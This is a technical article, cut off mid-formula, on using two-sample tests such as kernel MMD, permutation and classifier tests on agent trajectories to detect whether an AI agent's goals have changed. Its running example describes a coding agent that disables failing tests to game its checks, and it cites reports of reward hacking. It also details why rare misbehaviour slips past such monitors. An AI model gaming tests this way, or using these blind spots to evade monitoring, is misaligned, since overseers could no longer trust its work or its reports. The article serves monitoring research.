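# Can distribution-shift tests on agent trajectories reveal a change in the agent's goals?

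## Agent trajectories, distribution tests and goals

A distribution-shift test on agent trajectories statistically compares two collections of recorded runs of an AI agent to check whether the same process could have produced both. Developers can use such tests because agents change, sometimes without notice. Kaplan points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that providers update models under unchanged names and businesses fine-tune them for special work. Either step can alter behavior far from the task that prompted it. Many of these changes matter little. Changes in what the agent is trying to achieve are more worrying, and it is much less clear how much a comparison of recorded runs can reveal about them.

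A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. On each pass, the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model to inform its next choice. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a bug report that mentions a file, opens the file, notices a wrong comparison operator, corrects it, runs the tests and submits the fix. The trajectory is the full record of such a run, including the task, everything the agent wrote or did, and everything the environment returned.

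The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), for instance, the policy's inputs include webpage contents and tool outputs, and its actions are clicks, tool calls and pieces of text.

The probabilities matter because an unchanged agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. One agent solved 21.4 percent of the tasks in one run and 26.4 percent in another. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that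 serves the model also introduces variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then led to different solutions. A difference between two individual trajectories is therefore almost no evidence that the agent has changed, so a test has to compare distributions of trajectories.

### Three places where a shift can enter

Write $x$ for the task, $a_i$ for the agent's $i$-th action (with any reasoning or message that goes with it) and $o_i$ for the environment's response. Let $h_i$ be the history before action $i$: the task and all earlier actions and responses. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ with $L$ actions is then

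$$P(\tau) = p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\; E(o_i \mid h_i, a_i).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that this task comes up, $\pi$ is the policy, and $E$ gives the probability of each response from the environment. *BACAM* (2026), a paper on merging several agents into one, uses essentially this factorization. For example, suppose a task makes up 1 in 500 requests. The agent tries to open the right file with probability 0.8, and the file always opens. The agent then makes a particular edit with probability 0.5, and a slightly unreliable test suite passes the edit with probability 0.9. The trajectory has probability 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.00072.

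A change in any of the factors changes the distribution of trajectories. If users begin to send larger requests, $p(x)$ changes, and the agent will rewrite more code even though its policy is the same. If the provider retrains the model, $\pi$ changes. If a software package changes its interface, $E$ changes, so commands that used to work return errors and the agent gives up more often. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that agents draw on, describes this last case as environmental drift, in which a skill begins to misfire although nobody has edited it.

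Only a change in $\pi$ is a change in the agent, so it helps to know which factor changed. *What Changed?* (2026) uses simulated data streams in which either the inputs or the rule connecting inputs to answers shifted. Alarms that tracked a predictor's errors went off even when only the inputs had shifted, which would have led an operator to retrain for no reason.

The simplest remedy is to give both agents the same tasks. For any trajectory that both can produce, the ratio of its probabilities under the new and the reference process is

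$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\prod_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid h_i)}\cdot\frac{E_{\text{new}}(o_i \mid h_i,a_i)}{E_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid h_i,a_i)}.$$

If both agents run each task equally often, the first fraction equals 1 and drops out. Running both in identical copies of a frozen environment removes the $E$ fractions too, so any remaining difference comes from the policy. The environment's messages can still differ between the two sets because, as *BACAM* stresses, an early action changes what comes back and so changes every later history. For example, an agent that has started to run riskier commands will get more error messages even if the environment hasn't changed.

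The harness, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it, is the software around the model that determines what text reaches the model, how its actions are executed and when the run ends. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), each model worked through the same 570 cases under two harnesses. The success rate differed between harnesses by 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 6.8 points for GLM. Qwen's average difference was too small to separate from zero, but on 134 of the 570 cases it succeeded in most of its attempts under one harness and not under the other. A test on such data could easily report a shift between two sets of runs with identical model weights. The harness therefore has to stay fixed or count as part of the agent, in which case $\pi$ describes the model and harness together.

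Live use rarely allows matched tasks, because users choose what they ask, so researchers have to adjust for differences afterwards. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used trajectories from 80 models in 50 harnesses. For each behavioral feature, they estimated an average offset for each task category and each harness, then subtracted these offsets. This is sensible, but it only removes offsets that are the same for all models. If a harness helps one model and hinders another, as in the DeepSeek and GLM results, the remaining effect would look like a difference in policy.

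### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test can compare a reference set of trajectories, which represents accepted behavior, with a set of new ones. Its null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. For example, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises. The test offers the service several tools that do the same job, and the null hypothesis is that the service picks each tool with the same probability as a trusted copy of the advertised model.

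The tester then computes a test statistic, a single number that tends to be larger the more the two sets of runs differ. It can be as simple as the difference in average run length. Other options are the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from how similar the runs are to one another, and the accuracy of a classifier at telling the two sets apart. The choice matters because the test will miss a change that doesn't affect the statistic, however many runs there are.

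The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the agent is unchanged. The test reports a change when the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05. In a valid test, this level caps the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting a change when there is none. Power is the probability of reporting a change when there is one. It depends on the size and kind of the change, the statistic and the number of runs, so testers can't simply set it.

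Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent power. For a suite of 50 scenarios and a complex agent costing \$5 to \$15 per run, a single check would cost \$25,000 to \$75,000. With fewer runs, failing to detect a change means little. Whenever a comparison finds nothing, Kaplan therefore reports how large a change could still have gone unnoticed. He also runs a "null test", which compares two independent samples from the same model. If that comparison shows a difference, something is wrong with the measurement.

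Many textbook formulas for p-values assume that the data follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve. Trajectories don't, so the tester can use a permutation test, which doesn't need that assumption. If both sets of trajectories come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should not systematically change the statistic. The tester shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the statistic each time, and checks where the original value falls among the shuffled ones.

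In a small example, three reference runs used 11, 12 and 14 commands, and three new runs used 18, 20 and 23. The averages differ by 8. There are 20 ways to split six runs into two labeled groups of three, and only the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference as large as 8. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, even though the two sets don't overlap. Three runs per group can never reach the 0.05 level with this statistic. Four per group can, since there are then 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, about 0.03.

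With realistic numbers of runs there are far too many splits to list, so the tester draws $m$ shuffles at random and counts the number $b$ whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. The obvious p-value, $b/m$, is slightly wrong. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that it produces too many false alarms at the usual levels, and that the safe value is

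$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real labeling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. By their formula for the error, a tester who uses $b/m$ with 20 shuffles and a 5 percent level has a false-alarm rate of 2/21, about 9.5 percent. With thousands of shuffles the discrepancy is negligible for a single test, but it becomes serious for someone who runs many tests at once and gets some p-values of exactly zero.

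A more practical danger with agents is shuffling labels between runs that aren't comparable. The method requires that, under the null hypothesis, any run could equally well have carried either label. Runs of one hard task resemble each other more than they resemble runs of an easy task. If the new agent happened to get more of the hard tasks, shuffling labels across all runs will make the difference in tasks look like a change in the agent. Wang and colleagues avoid this by shuffling labels only among responses to the same prompt template. Kaplan treats each question, with all its paraphrases, as a single unit, because answers to six wordings of one question are not six independent pieces of evidence.

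### Goal-relevant changes and harmless shifts

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the distributions differ, so relating the difference to goals requires a separate definition. A change in behavior is goal-relevant if it makes a different account of what the agent pursues more likely.

One way to make this precise comes from Bayesian inverse planning, a method for inferring goals by comparing how probable each candidate goal makes the observed actions. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) applies it with a language model supplying approximate probabilities. Take two accounts of a coding agent: $g$, that it aims to fix the bug, and $g'$, that it aims to make the test suite report success. For a single trajectory, the evidence for $g'$ over $g$ is

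$$\log\frac{P(\tau\mid g')}{P(\tau\mid g)} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid h_i, g')}{\pi(a_i\mid h_i, g)}.$$

The task and environment factors are the same under both goals, so they cancel. Opening the relevant file is about equally likely under either goal and adds almost nothing to the sum, while switching off the failing test is much more likely under $g'$ and adds a lot. A change is goal-relevant if it shifts this sum relative to the reference set. Estimating the probabilities well enough to infer a goal from behavior is a harder problem, and the definition doesn't assume that anyone can do it.

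A harmless shift is a real distribution shift that changes neither what the agent pursues nor how well it serves its users. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) develop a similar idea for ordinary predictors in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argue that testing only for shift raises needless alarms, which waste time and money, and that an alarm should sound only when a chosen measure of error has risen by more than a set tolerance. Their approach relies on eventually learning the right answers in order to count errors, but there are usually no such answers for an agent's goals.

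The two definitions leave a gap between them. An agent that has become worse at its job, say because a cheaper model now runs behind the same name, may be pursuing just what it pursued before. That shift is not harmless, and it isn't goal-relevant either. For the question of goals it belongs with the changes that are not goal-relevant, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Goal-relevant change | No goal-relevant change |
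|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The test detects a change that matters | An alarm with no bearing on goals: chance, a harmless shift or a loss of skill |
| No alarm | The test misses a change that matters | Correct silence |

The false-alarm rate covers only some of the alarms in the upper right cell, those that arise by chance when nothing has changed. When the agent has changed harmlessly, the null hypothesis is false and the test is right to reject it, which it is more likely to do with more runs. A tester can therefore hold the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and still get many alarms that have nothing to do with goals.

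### A running example

One example is a coding agent that receives bug reports, each with a failing test that reproduces the bug. Every run ends in one of four ways: the agent makes a small patch, rewrites the whole module, gives up, or disables the failing test. In the reference set, the agent never disables the test.

Coding agents sometimes disable tests. Programmers can mark a test so that the test software skips it or expects it to fail, and the suite then passes with the bug still there. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, counts adding such a marker to an existing project test as reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the work. The Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), found test tampering, which includes adding these markers, in 3.69 percent of one model's training runs.

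Now suppose that the agent changes in one of two ways, with the tasks and the environment held fixed:

| Ending | Reference | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Module rewrite | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Giving up | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Disabling the failing test | 0% | 0% | 1% |

We assume change A is harmless, meaning that the rewrites fix the bugs as well as the patches do and users are equally happy with either. Change B is relevant to the agent's goals because in one run out of a hundred, the agent now makes the test suite pass without fixing anything. This behavior fits much better with the goal of passing the suite than with the goal of fixing bugs.

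Classifying runs by four endings discards a lot of information. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, proposes tracking how often an update changes the type of outcome, but notes that this cannot detect a change in content when the type stays the same. If an agent began slipping security holes into its small patches, no number in the table would change. Changes A and B do alter the endings, but A moves ten runs in a hundred from one ending to another, while B moves one.

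## Theory: kernel tests and what the kernel can see

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of runs using a kernel, a function $k(\tau,\tau')$ that scores how similar two trajectories are. For the coding agent of the running example, a simple kernel gives 1 to two runs with the same ending (small patch, module rewrite, giving up or disabled test) and 0 to any other pair. MMD depends on the trajectories only through these scores, so the tester's choice of kernel largely determines which changes the test can detect.

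### From similarities to a distance

Let $r$ and $r'$ be two independent runs of the reference agent, and $s$ and $s'$ two independent runs of the new one. If the agents behave alike, a run of one should resemble the other agent's runs as much as it resembles its own agent's. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, turn this into a number:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(r,r') + \mathbb{E}\,k(s,s') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,s).$$

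This is the average similarity within each agent's runs, minus twice the average similarity across the two agents.

To see why it is a squared distance, note that a valid (positive definite) kernel amounts to giving every trajectory a vector $\phi(\tau)$ and taking inner products, so that $k(\tau,\tau') = \phi(\tau)\cdot\phi(\tau')$. With the same-ending kernel, the vector has four entries, with a 1 for the run's ending and 0 elsewhere. Let $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ be the average vectors of the two agents. Then

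$$\|\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \mu_{\text{ref}}\cdot\mu_{\text{ref}} + \mu_{\text{new}}\cdot\mu_{\text{new}} - 2\,\mu_{\text{ref}}\cdot\mu_{\text{new}},$$

and each product on the right is one of the average similarities above. The true squared MMD therefore can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when the two average vectors coincide.

With $m$ reference runs and $n$ new ones, the unbiased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of different runs:

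$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(r_i,r_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(s_i,s_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,s_j).$$

Suppose three reference runs ended in a patch, a patch and a rewrite, and three new runs ended in a patch, a rewrite and a disabled test. One of the three reference pairs matches, none of the new pairs do, and three of the nine cross pairs match. The estimate is 1/3 + 0 − 2/3, or −1/3. Although it estimates a squared distance, it must sometimes fall below zero to average zero when the agents are the same. Counting each run as a match with itself would give 2/9 here, but that version is too high on average.

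### Running the test

The tester first chooses the kernel and the false-alarm rate, then computes the similarity of every pair of runs and calculates the estimate. Two sets of 200 runs need 79,800 similarities. A permutation test then gives the p-value. The shuffling takes little compute because the similarities stay the same and only their grouping changes. Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that need no shuffling and hold for any distribution, but they are conservative, so the test misses more changes.

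When both agents have run the same tasks, the test should compare them task by task. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, apply MMD to agent trajectories to check whether changes such as rewording the instructions alter what an agent does. They run each task several times under both conditions, estimate squared MMD separately for each task and average the results. Negative estimates should be kept in the average, because they cancel the positive ones when nothing has changed, and rounding them up to zero would cause false alarms.

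Glaser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models*, need only one run per agent per task. Their method, built for models that design proteins, uses a second kernel $k_X$ for the similarity of the inputs. In terms of agents, take tasks $x_i$ and $x_j$, with reference runs $r_i, r_j$ and new runs $s_i, s_j$. The contribution of this pair of tasks is

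$$k_X(x_i,x_j)\,\big[k(r_i,r_j)+k(s_i,s_j)-k(r_i,s_j)-k(s_i,r_j)\big],$$

and the statistic averages this over all pairs of tasks. Instead of shuffling every label, the tester randomly swaps the two runs within each task, and Glaser and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the chosen false-alarm rate. It can also detect changes that cancel out overall. If an agent starts rewriting modules for simple bugs and stops rewriting them for hard ones, its total share of rewrites may stay at 25 percent. A test that pools the endings of all runs finds nothing, whereas the paired version can find the change if $k_X$ separates simple bugs from hard ones.

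### Where the difference lies

MMD has a second definition, which helps in interpreting an alarm. Imagine assigning every possible trajectory a score $f(\tau)$ so as to make the average score of reference runs exceed that of new runs by as much as possible, under a limit on how large and uneven the scores may be. The biggest achievable gap is the MMD, and the scoring function that achieves it is called the witness function. Gretton and colleagues show that it is proportional to

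$$f^*(\tau) \propto \mathbb{E}\,k(r,\tau) - \mathbb{E}\,k(s,\tau).$$

The witness function is positive for trajectories that resemble the reference runs more and negative for those that resemble the new runs more. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The two have the same mean and variance, but the witness function is negative at the center and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has higher density.

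A tester can compute this witness score for every new run and read the runs with the most negative scores. With the same-ending kernel, a run's score is proportional to the old share of runs with its ending minus the new share. In change B, the agent disables the failing test in 1 percent of runs and gives up 1 percentage point less often. The score is then proportional to −0.01 for disabled tests, +0.01 for giving up and zero for the other endings, so the tester would read the runs with disabled tests first.

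It works less well if change A, the harmless move from patches to rewrites in 10 percent of runs, happens at the same time. Rewrites then score −0.10, while disabled tests still score −0.01. Someone who reads only the most extreme runs will see rewrites and may conclude that the alarm was harmless.

### What a zero guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel, a similarity score that falls smoothly as the distance between two vectors grows, is characteristic. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two isn't, because it can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. If a tester applied this kernel to run lengths, an agent could start producing a few extremely long runs without changing the true MMD, as long as its other runs shifted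 enough to keep the mean and variance the same.

The guarantee covers only the objects that go into the kernel. Suppose the tester first reduces each trajectory $\tau$ to a summary $g(\tau)$, such as its ending. If two agents have the same distribution of summaries, MMD is exactly zero for any kernel applied to those summaries, and more runs won't change that. The same-ending kernel is characteristic for endings, but it still gives an MMD of zero for the agent that slips security holes into its small patches.

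Raj and colleagues ran into a mild case of this. In two of their runs, an agent called the same tool with the same list of personality traits, but only one call set an optional scale. Their records kept only the tool's name, so the two actions looked identical. The same omission would hide the difference between deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer's database if both went through one "delete" tool.

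Embeddings are summaries too. A Gaussian kernel on embeddings can in principle detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings, but it can't detect differences that the embedding model discarded. Embedding models sometimes discard whether a statement is affirmed or denied.

Giving the kernel complete trajectories avoids this loss, but it doesn't guarantee detection with a realistic number of runs. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easy to adapt to agents. Suppose someone records 10,000 runs of an agent, then replaces the agent with a program that replays a random recording each time. The two processes are different, but 100 runs of the program have about a 61 percent chance of containing no repeats, and in that case no test can distinguish them from 100 fresh runs of the agent. With a characteristic kernel, enough runs will eventually expose any fixed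 difference, but the number needed can be arbitrarily large unless the tester assumes something about the kind of change.

### Kernels for trajectories

**Exact match.** An exact-match kernel is useless on complete trajectories because two long runs are almost never identical. When no two runs match, all the similarities are zero, and so is the estimate, whether or not the agent has changed. Exact match needs coarse categories, such as the four endings, and so misses all the detail within each category.

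**Action histograms.** Raj and colleagues count how often each action occurs in a run, convert the counts to proportions, and compare two runs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far two sets of proportions lie from their average. The kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\,\text{JSD})$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls. It is a valid kernel, but it gives rare actions little weight. For example, two runs of 20 actions might match except that the first makes five edits, while the second makes four and disables the failing test. Their divergence is about 0.019, so with $\gamma = 1$ their similarity is 0.98.

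The histogram also discards order. An agent that asks for permission and then deletes a file has the same histogram as one that deletes the file and then asks. Raj and colleagues observed agents that kept a stable mix of tools but used them in a different order.

**Edit distance.** An obvious way to include order is to count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one action sequence into the other. The difficulty is that edit distance doesn't behave like a distance between vectors. MMD has an equivalent form based on distances $d$ instead of similarities, the generalized energy distance, which Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, write as

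$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(r,s) - \mathbb{E}\,d(r,r') - \mathbb{E}\,d(s,s').$$

For suitable distances, twice the average distance between the two agents' runs, minus the average distances within each agent's runs, is never negative. *On Recursive Edit Distance Kernels with Application to Time Series Classification* (2010) gives a counterexample for edit distance, using five short strings that we can read as runs of three actions each. The reference agent produces *abc* and *bad* equally often, and the new agent produces *dab*, *adc* and *bcd* equally often. The average distance is 5/3 between the agents, 3/2 within the reference agent and 2 within the new one. The result is 10/3 − 3/2 − 2 = −1/6, even though the agents have no run in common.

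A permutation test with this statistic keeps its false-alarm rate, because shuffling controls that rate for any statistic. But the test flags a change only when the statistic is unusually large, and here its true value is below zero. With many runs, the test will almost never detect this change, and adding more runs makes detection even less likely.

Converting the distance to a similarity, $\exp(-\lambda d)$, doesn't reliably fix this. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the squared MMD in the example is about −0.003. According to *Rational Kernels* (2019), edit distance has the required property only when the alphabet contains a single symbol, meaning the agent has only one possible action. *Efficient Global String Kernel with Random Features* (2019) notes that people use such kernels anyway.

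**Global alignment.** Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006), in *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, replace the single best match between two sequences with a sum over all possible alignments. An alignment can stretch either sequence by repeating items, and it contributes the product of the similarities of the items it pairs up. To compute the sum, start a table $T$ with $T(0,0)=1$ and zeros elsewhere along its first row and column, then fill in each remaining cell from three of its neighbors:

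$$T(i,j) = \kappa(a_i, b_j)\,\big[T(i-1,j-1) + T(i-1,j) + T(i,j-1)\big].$$

Here $\kappa$ is the similarity of two individual actions, and the last cell of the table holds the kernel's value. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 for identical actions and 0.1 for different ones, and the kernel is rescaled so that every run has similarity 1 with itself. The run "open, test" has a similarity of 0.61 with "open, test, test", but only 0.17 with "open, edit, test", although each is one insertion away from it in edit distance. The alignment kernel counts rerunning the tests as a small change and making an edit as a larger one, which seems reasonable for a coding agent. The kernel would be a poor choice if the repetition itself mattered, as with an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden command.

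*Kernels for sequentially ordered data* (2016) notes that this kernel isn't valid for every choice of $\kappa$. Cuturi and colleagues prove that it is valid if $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ is itself a valid kernel, and the values 1 and 0.1 meet this condition. Long sequences cause a more stubborn problem. In their speech data, a sequence's similarity to itself was many orders of magnitude larger than its similarity to any other. After rescaling, such a kernel is nearly zero for every pair of different runs, so the test has the same problem as with exact match on complete trajectories. Cuturi and colleagues took logarithms to shrink the gap, which worked well for recognizing spoken letters, but the resulting kernel is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

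**Embeddings.** A tester can also turn each trajectory into a vector with an embedding model and apply a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|u-v\|^2/\gamma^2)$. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. This method handles free text and needs no list of actions, but the result depends on which information the embedding model keeps, and the vectors have many dimensions.

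### The kernel calculation for the running example

With the same-ending kernel, squared MMD takes a very simple form. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of ending $i$ under the reference and the new agent, Gretton and colleagues show that

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2.$$

Change A lowers the share of patches from 0.70 to 0.60 and raises the share of rewrites from 0.25 to 0.35, so its squared MMD is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. Change B lowers the share of giving up from 0.05 to 0.04 and raises the share of disabled tests from 0 to 0.01, so its squared MMD is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. Change A's squared MMD is a hundred times larger, even though A is harmless and B bears on the agent's goals.

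These values have to stand out from chance variation. Gretton and colleagues' variance formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.011 when nothing has changed and each set has 100 runs. Change A's true value is nearly twice that, but the test would still miss it more than half the time. The test would need about 10,000 runs in each set to detect change B as reliably. By comparison, a tester who already knew to look for disabled tests would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in 300 runs of the new agent.

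The hundredfold gap comes from the kernel as well as from the agent, and other kernels on the same four endings give different results:

| Kernel | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Same ending | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Same ending, with rare endings weighted up | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| Patches and rewrites count as 99% similar | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The second row divides each squared difference by the average of the two shares. This follows the logic of Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which Gretton and colleagues note is better for testing whether categories follow a known distribution. The gap shrinks to a factor of about two, because a rise from 0 to 1 percent now counts about fifty times as much as a rise from 25 to 26 percent. But the weighting also increases the influence of rare categories that are harmless. And it needs categories that recur often enough to have a measurable share, while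 complete trajectories don't recur that often.

The third row treats rewriting a module as nearly the same as patching it. Changes A and B now score equally. The number of runs that change B needs to reach the same borderline position falls from about 10,000 to about 2,500, because ordinary variation between patches and rewrites no longer adds much noise. However, the test can now detect almost no shift between patches and rewrites, even one that reflects a change of goal. The tester also had to know beforehand which differences were harmless.

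### Rare changes and many dimensions

Change B scores so low mainly because it is rare, and the same penalty applies under any valid kernel. Suppose that in a fraction $e$ of its runs, an agent now behaves in way $v$ instead of way $u$. Averages are linear, so its average vector moves from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ to $\mu_{\text{ref}} + e(\mu_v - \mu_u)$, and therefore

$$\text{MMD}^2 = e^2\,\|\mu_v-\mu_u\|^2.$$

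With the same-ending kernel, the last factor is 2 for any two different endings, so the product is 0.02 for $e = 0.1$ and 0.0002 for $e = 0.01$. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest MMD the test can detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. An agent that misbehaves a tenth as often, in the same way, therefore takes about a hundred times as many runs to detect. This is a problem for tests meant to reveal goals, because an agent with a new goal may act on it only in the few runs where doing so is to its advantage.

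A kernel that gives $u$ and $v$ a very low similarity can only partly compensate, because the last factor can't exceed 2 when similarities range from 0 to 1. The histogram kernel gave a similarity of 0.98 for two runs that differed in one action out of 20, which makes the factor about 0.04.

Adding dimensions weakens the test further. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that MMD itself can shrink toward zero as dimensions are added, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero even if the estimation error stays the same. People have often believed that dimension doesn't weaken the test because the standard bound on this error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

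Reddi and colleagues also argue that researchers had made the problem easier in some reassuring simulations without saying so. If one bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions is centered at the origin and another at (1, 1, …, 1), each added dimension gives the test another difference to detect, and power hardly falls. They call a comparison fair if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, stays constant as $d$ grows. Centering the second distribution at (1, 0, …, 0) keeps it constant because the added coordinates contain only noise. In that setup, power fell with dimension for every bandwidth they tried.

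For two such distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate and a distance $\Delta$ between their centers, they derive the approximation

$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

A common rule sets the bandwidth $\gamma$ to the median distance between observations, which here grows like $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Squared MMD then falls roughly as $1/d$. With $\Delta = \sigma = 1$, it is about 0.033 in 10 dimensions and 0.00037 in 1,000, even though the distributions differ by the same amount in both cases. Sampling noise also shrinks, but more slowly. If the bandwidth stays fixed as $d$ grows, squared MMD falls exponentially. Reddi and colleagues find that the median rule also leads to an exponential fall for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, and that a much larger bandwidth works better in that case.

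These calculations assume that coordinates vary independently. Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, so an embedding with 1,000 numbers probably behaves like one with fewer dimensions. Still, rarity and high dimension both reduce squared MMD, and the reductions multiply. If 1 percent of runs move by one standard deviation along one of 1,000 coordinates, squared MMD is about 0.00000004.

High dimension also narrows the kinds of change that a test can detect. Chakraborty and Zhang study the energy distance with ordinary Euclidean distance as the number of dimensions grows and the number of observations stays fixed. Under conditions that include only weak dependence between coordinates, the leading part of the energy distance depends only on differences in the means and in the total variance. If an agent's runs used to cluster around one style and now split between two opposite ones,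 their mean and total variance could stay the same, and the test would then be unlikely to detect the change.

Their remedy is to divide the coordinates into small groups, measure the distance within each group, and take the square root of the sum. This test can detect any difference in the distribution of a single group, but not a change that affects only how the groups vary together. They leave the tester to choose the groups using knowledge of the subject, which is hard to do for embeddings because their individual coordinates usually have no clear meaning.

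## Theory: classifier tests and black-box shift detection

A tester who uses a kernel has to decide beforehand which runs count as similar. In a classifier two-sample test, a classifier instead learns from the runs to tell the two agents apart. If the agents behave alike, it will do no better than chance on new runs.

### Training a classifier to tell the agents apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. The tester labels each run "reference" or "new", with equal numbers of both, then shuffles the runs and splits them into a training part and a held-out part. The tester trains a classifier on the first part and uses it to predict the labels in the second. Without the split, a flexible classifier could memorize the runs and appear to distinguish two identical agents.

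The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on held-out runs. If the agents are the same, each guess has a one-half chance of being right, so the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. With 200 held-out runs, the classifier must get at least 113 right for a p-value below 0.05.

A classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value, and the tester can also read the runs that the classifier most confidently labels "new". The method can work well on text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it to tell conference papers on Bayesian inference from papers on neuroscience. With 394 held-out papers, it detected the difference in all 500 trials. But the two fields use different vocabulary, so telling their papers apart is much easier than finding a rare change in an agent.

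A classifier will also use any difference it can find, however trivial. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with computer-generated ones, their tests reached almost perfect accuracy whether the generated images looked good or bad, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They got more useful rankings after passing all the images through a network trained on natural photographs and comparing its outputs. With agents, a new version number in the log header could have the same effect as the checkerboard pattern. The test would correctly detect that the trajectories differ, but the difference would have nothing to do with goals.

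### How accurate the best classifier can be

Suppose a classifier knew exactly how likely each agent was to produce each trajectory. Its best guess would always be the agent more likely to have produced the run. With equal numbers of runs, it would be right with probability

$$\frac12\sum_\tau \max\big(P_{\text{ref}}(\tau),P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\big)=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{TV},\qquad \text{TV}=\frac12\sum_\tau\big|P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)-P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\big|.$$

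The equality holds because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference over all sets of trajectories between the two agents' probabilities of producing a trajectory in the set. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) states the same result in terms of the classifier's error.

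In the running example, suppose the agents differ only in how their runs end. Change A moves 10 percent of runs from patches to rewrites, so TV is 0.10 and the best possible accuracy is 0.55. Under change B, the agent disables the failing test in 1 percent of runs, so TV is 0.01 and the best possible accuracy is 0.505. On 200 held-out runs, the best possible classifier would get about 101 right under change B, but 113 are needed to detect a shift.

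Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for power. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\delta$ and there are $n$ held-out runs, then

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}-z/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\delta^2}}\right),$$

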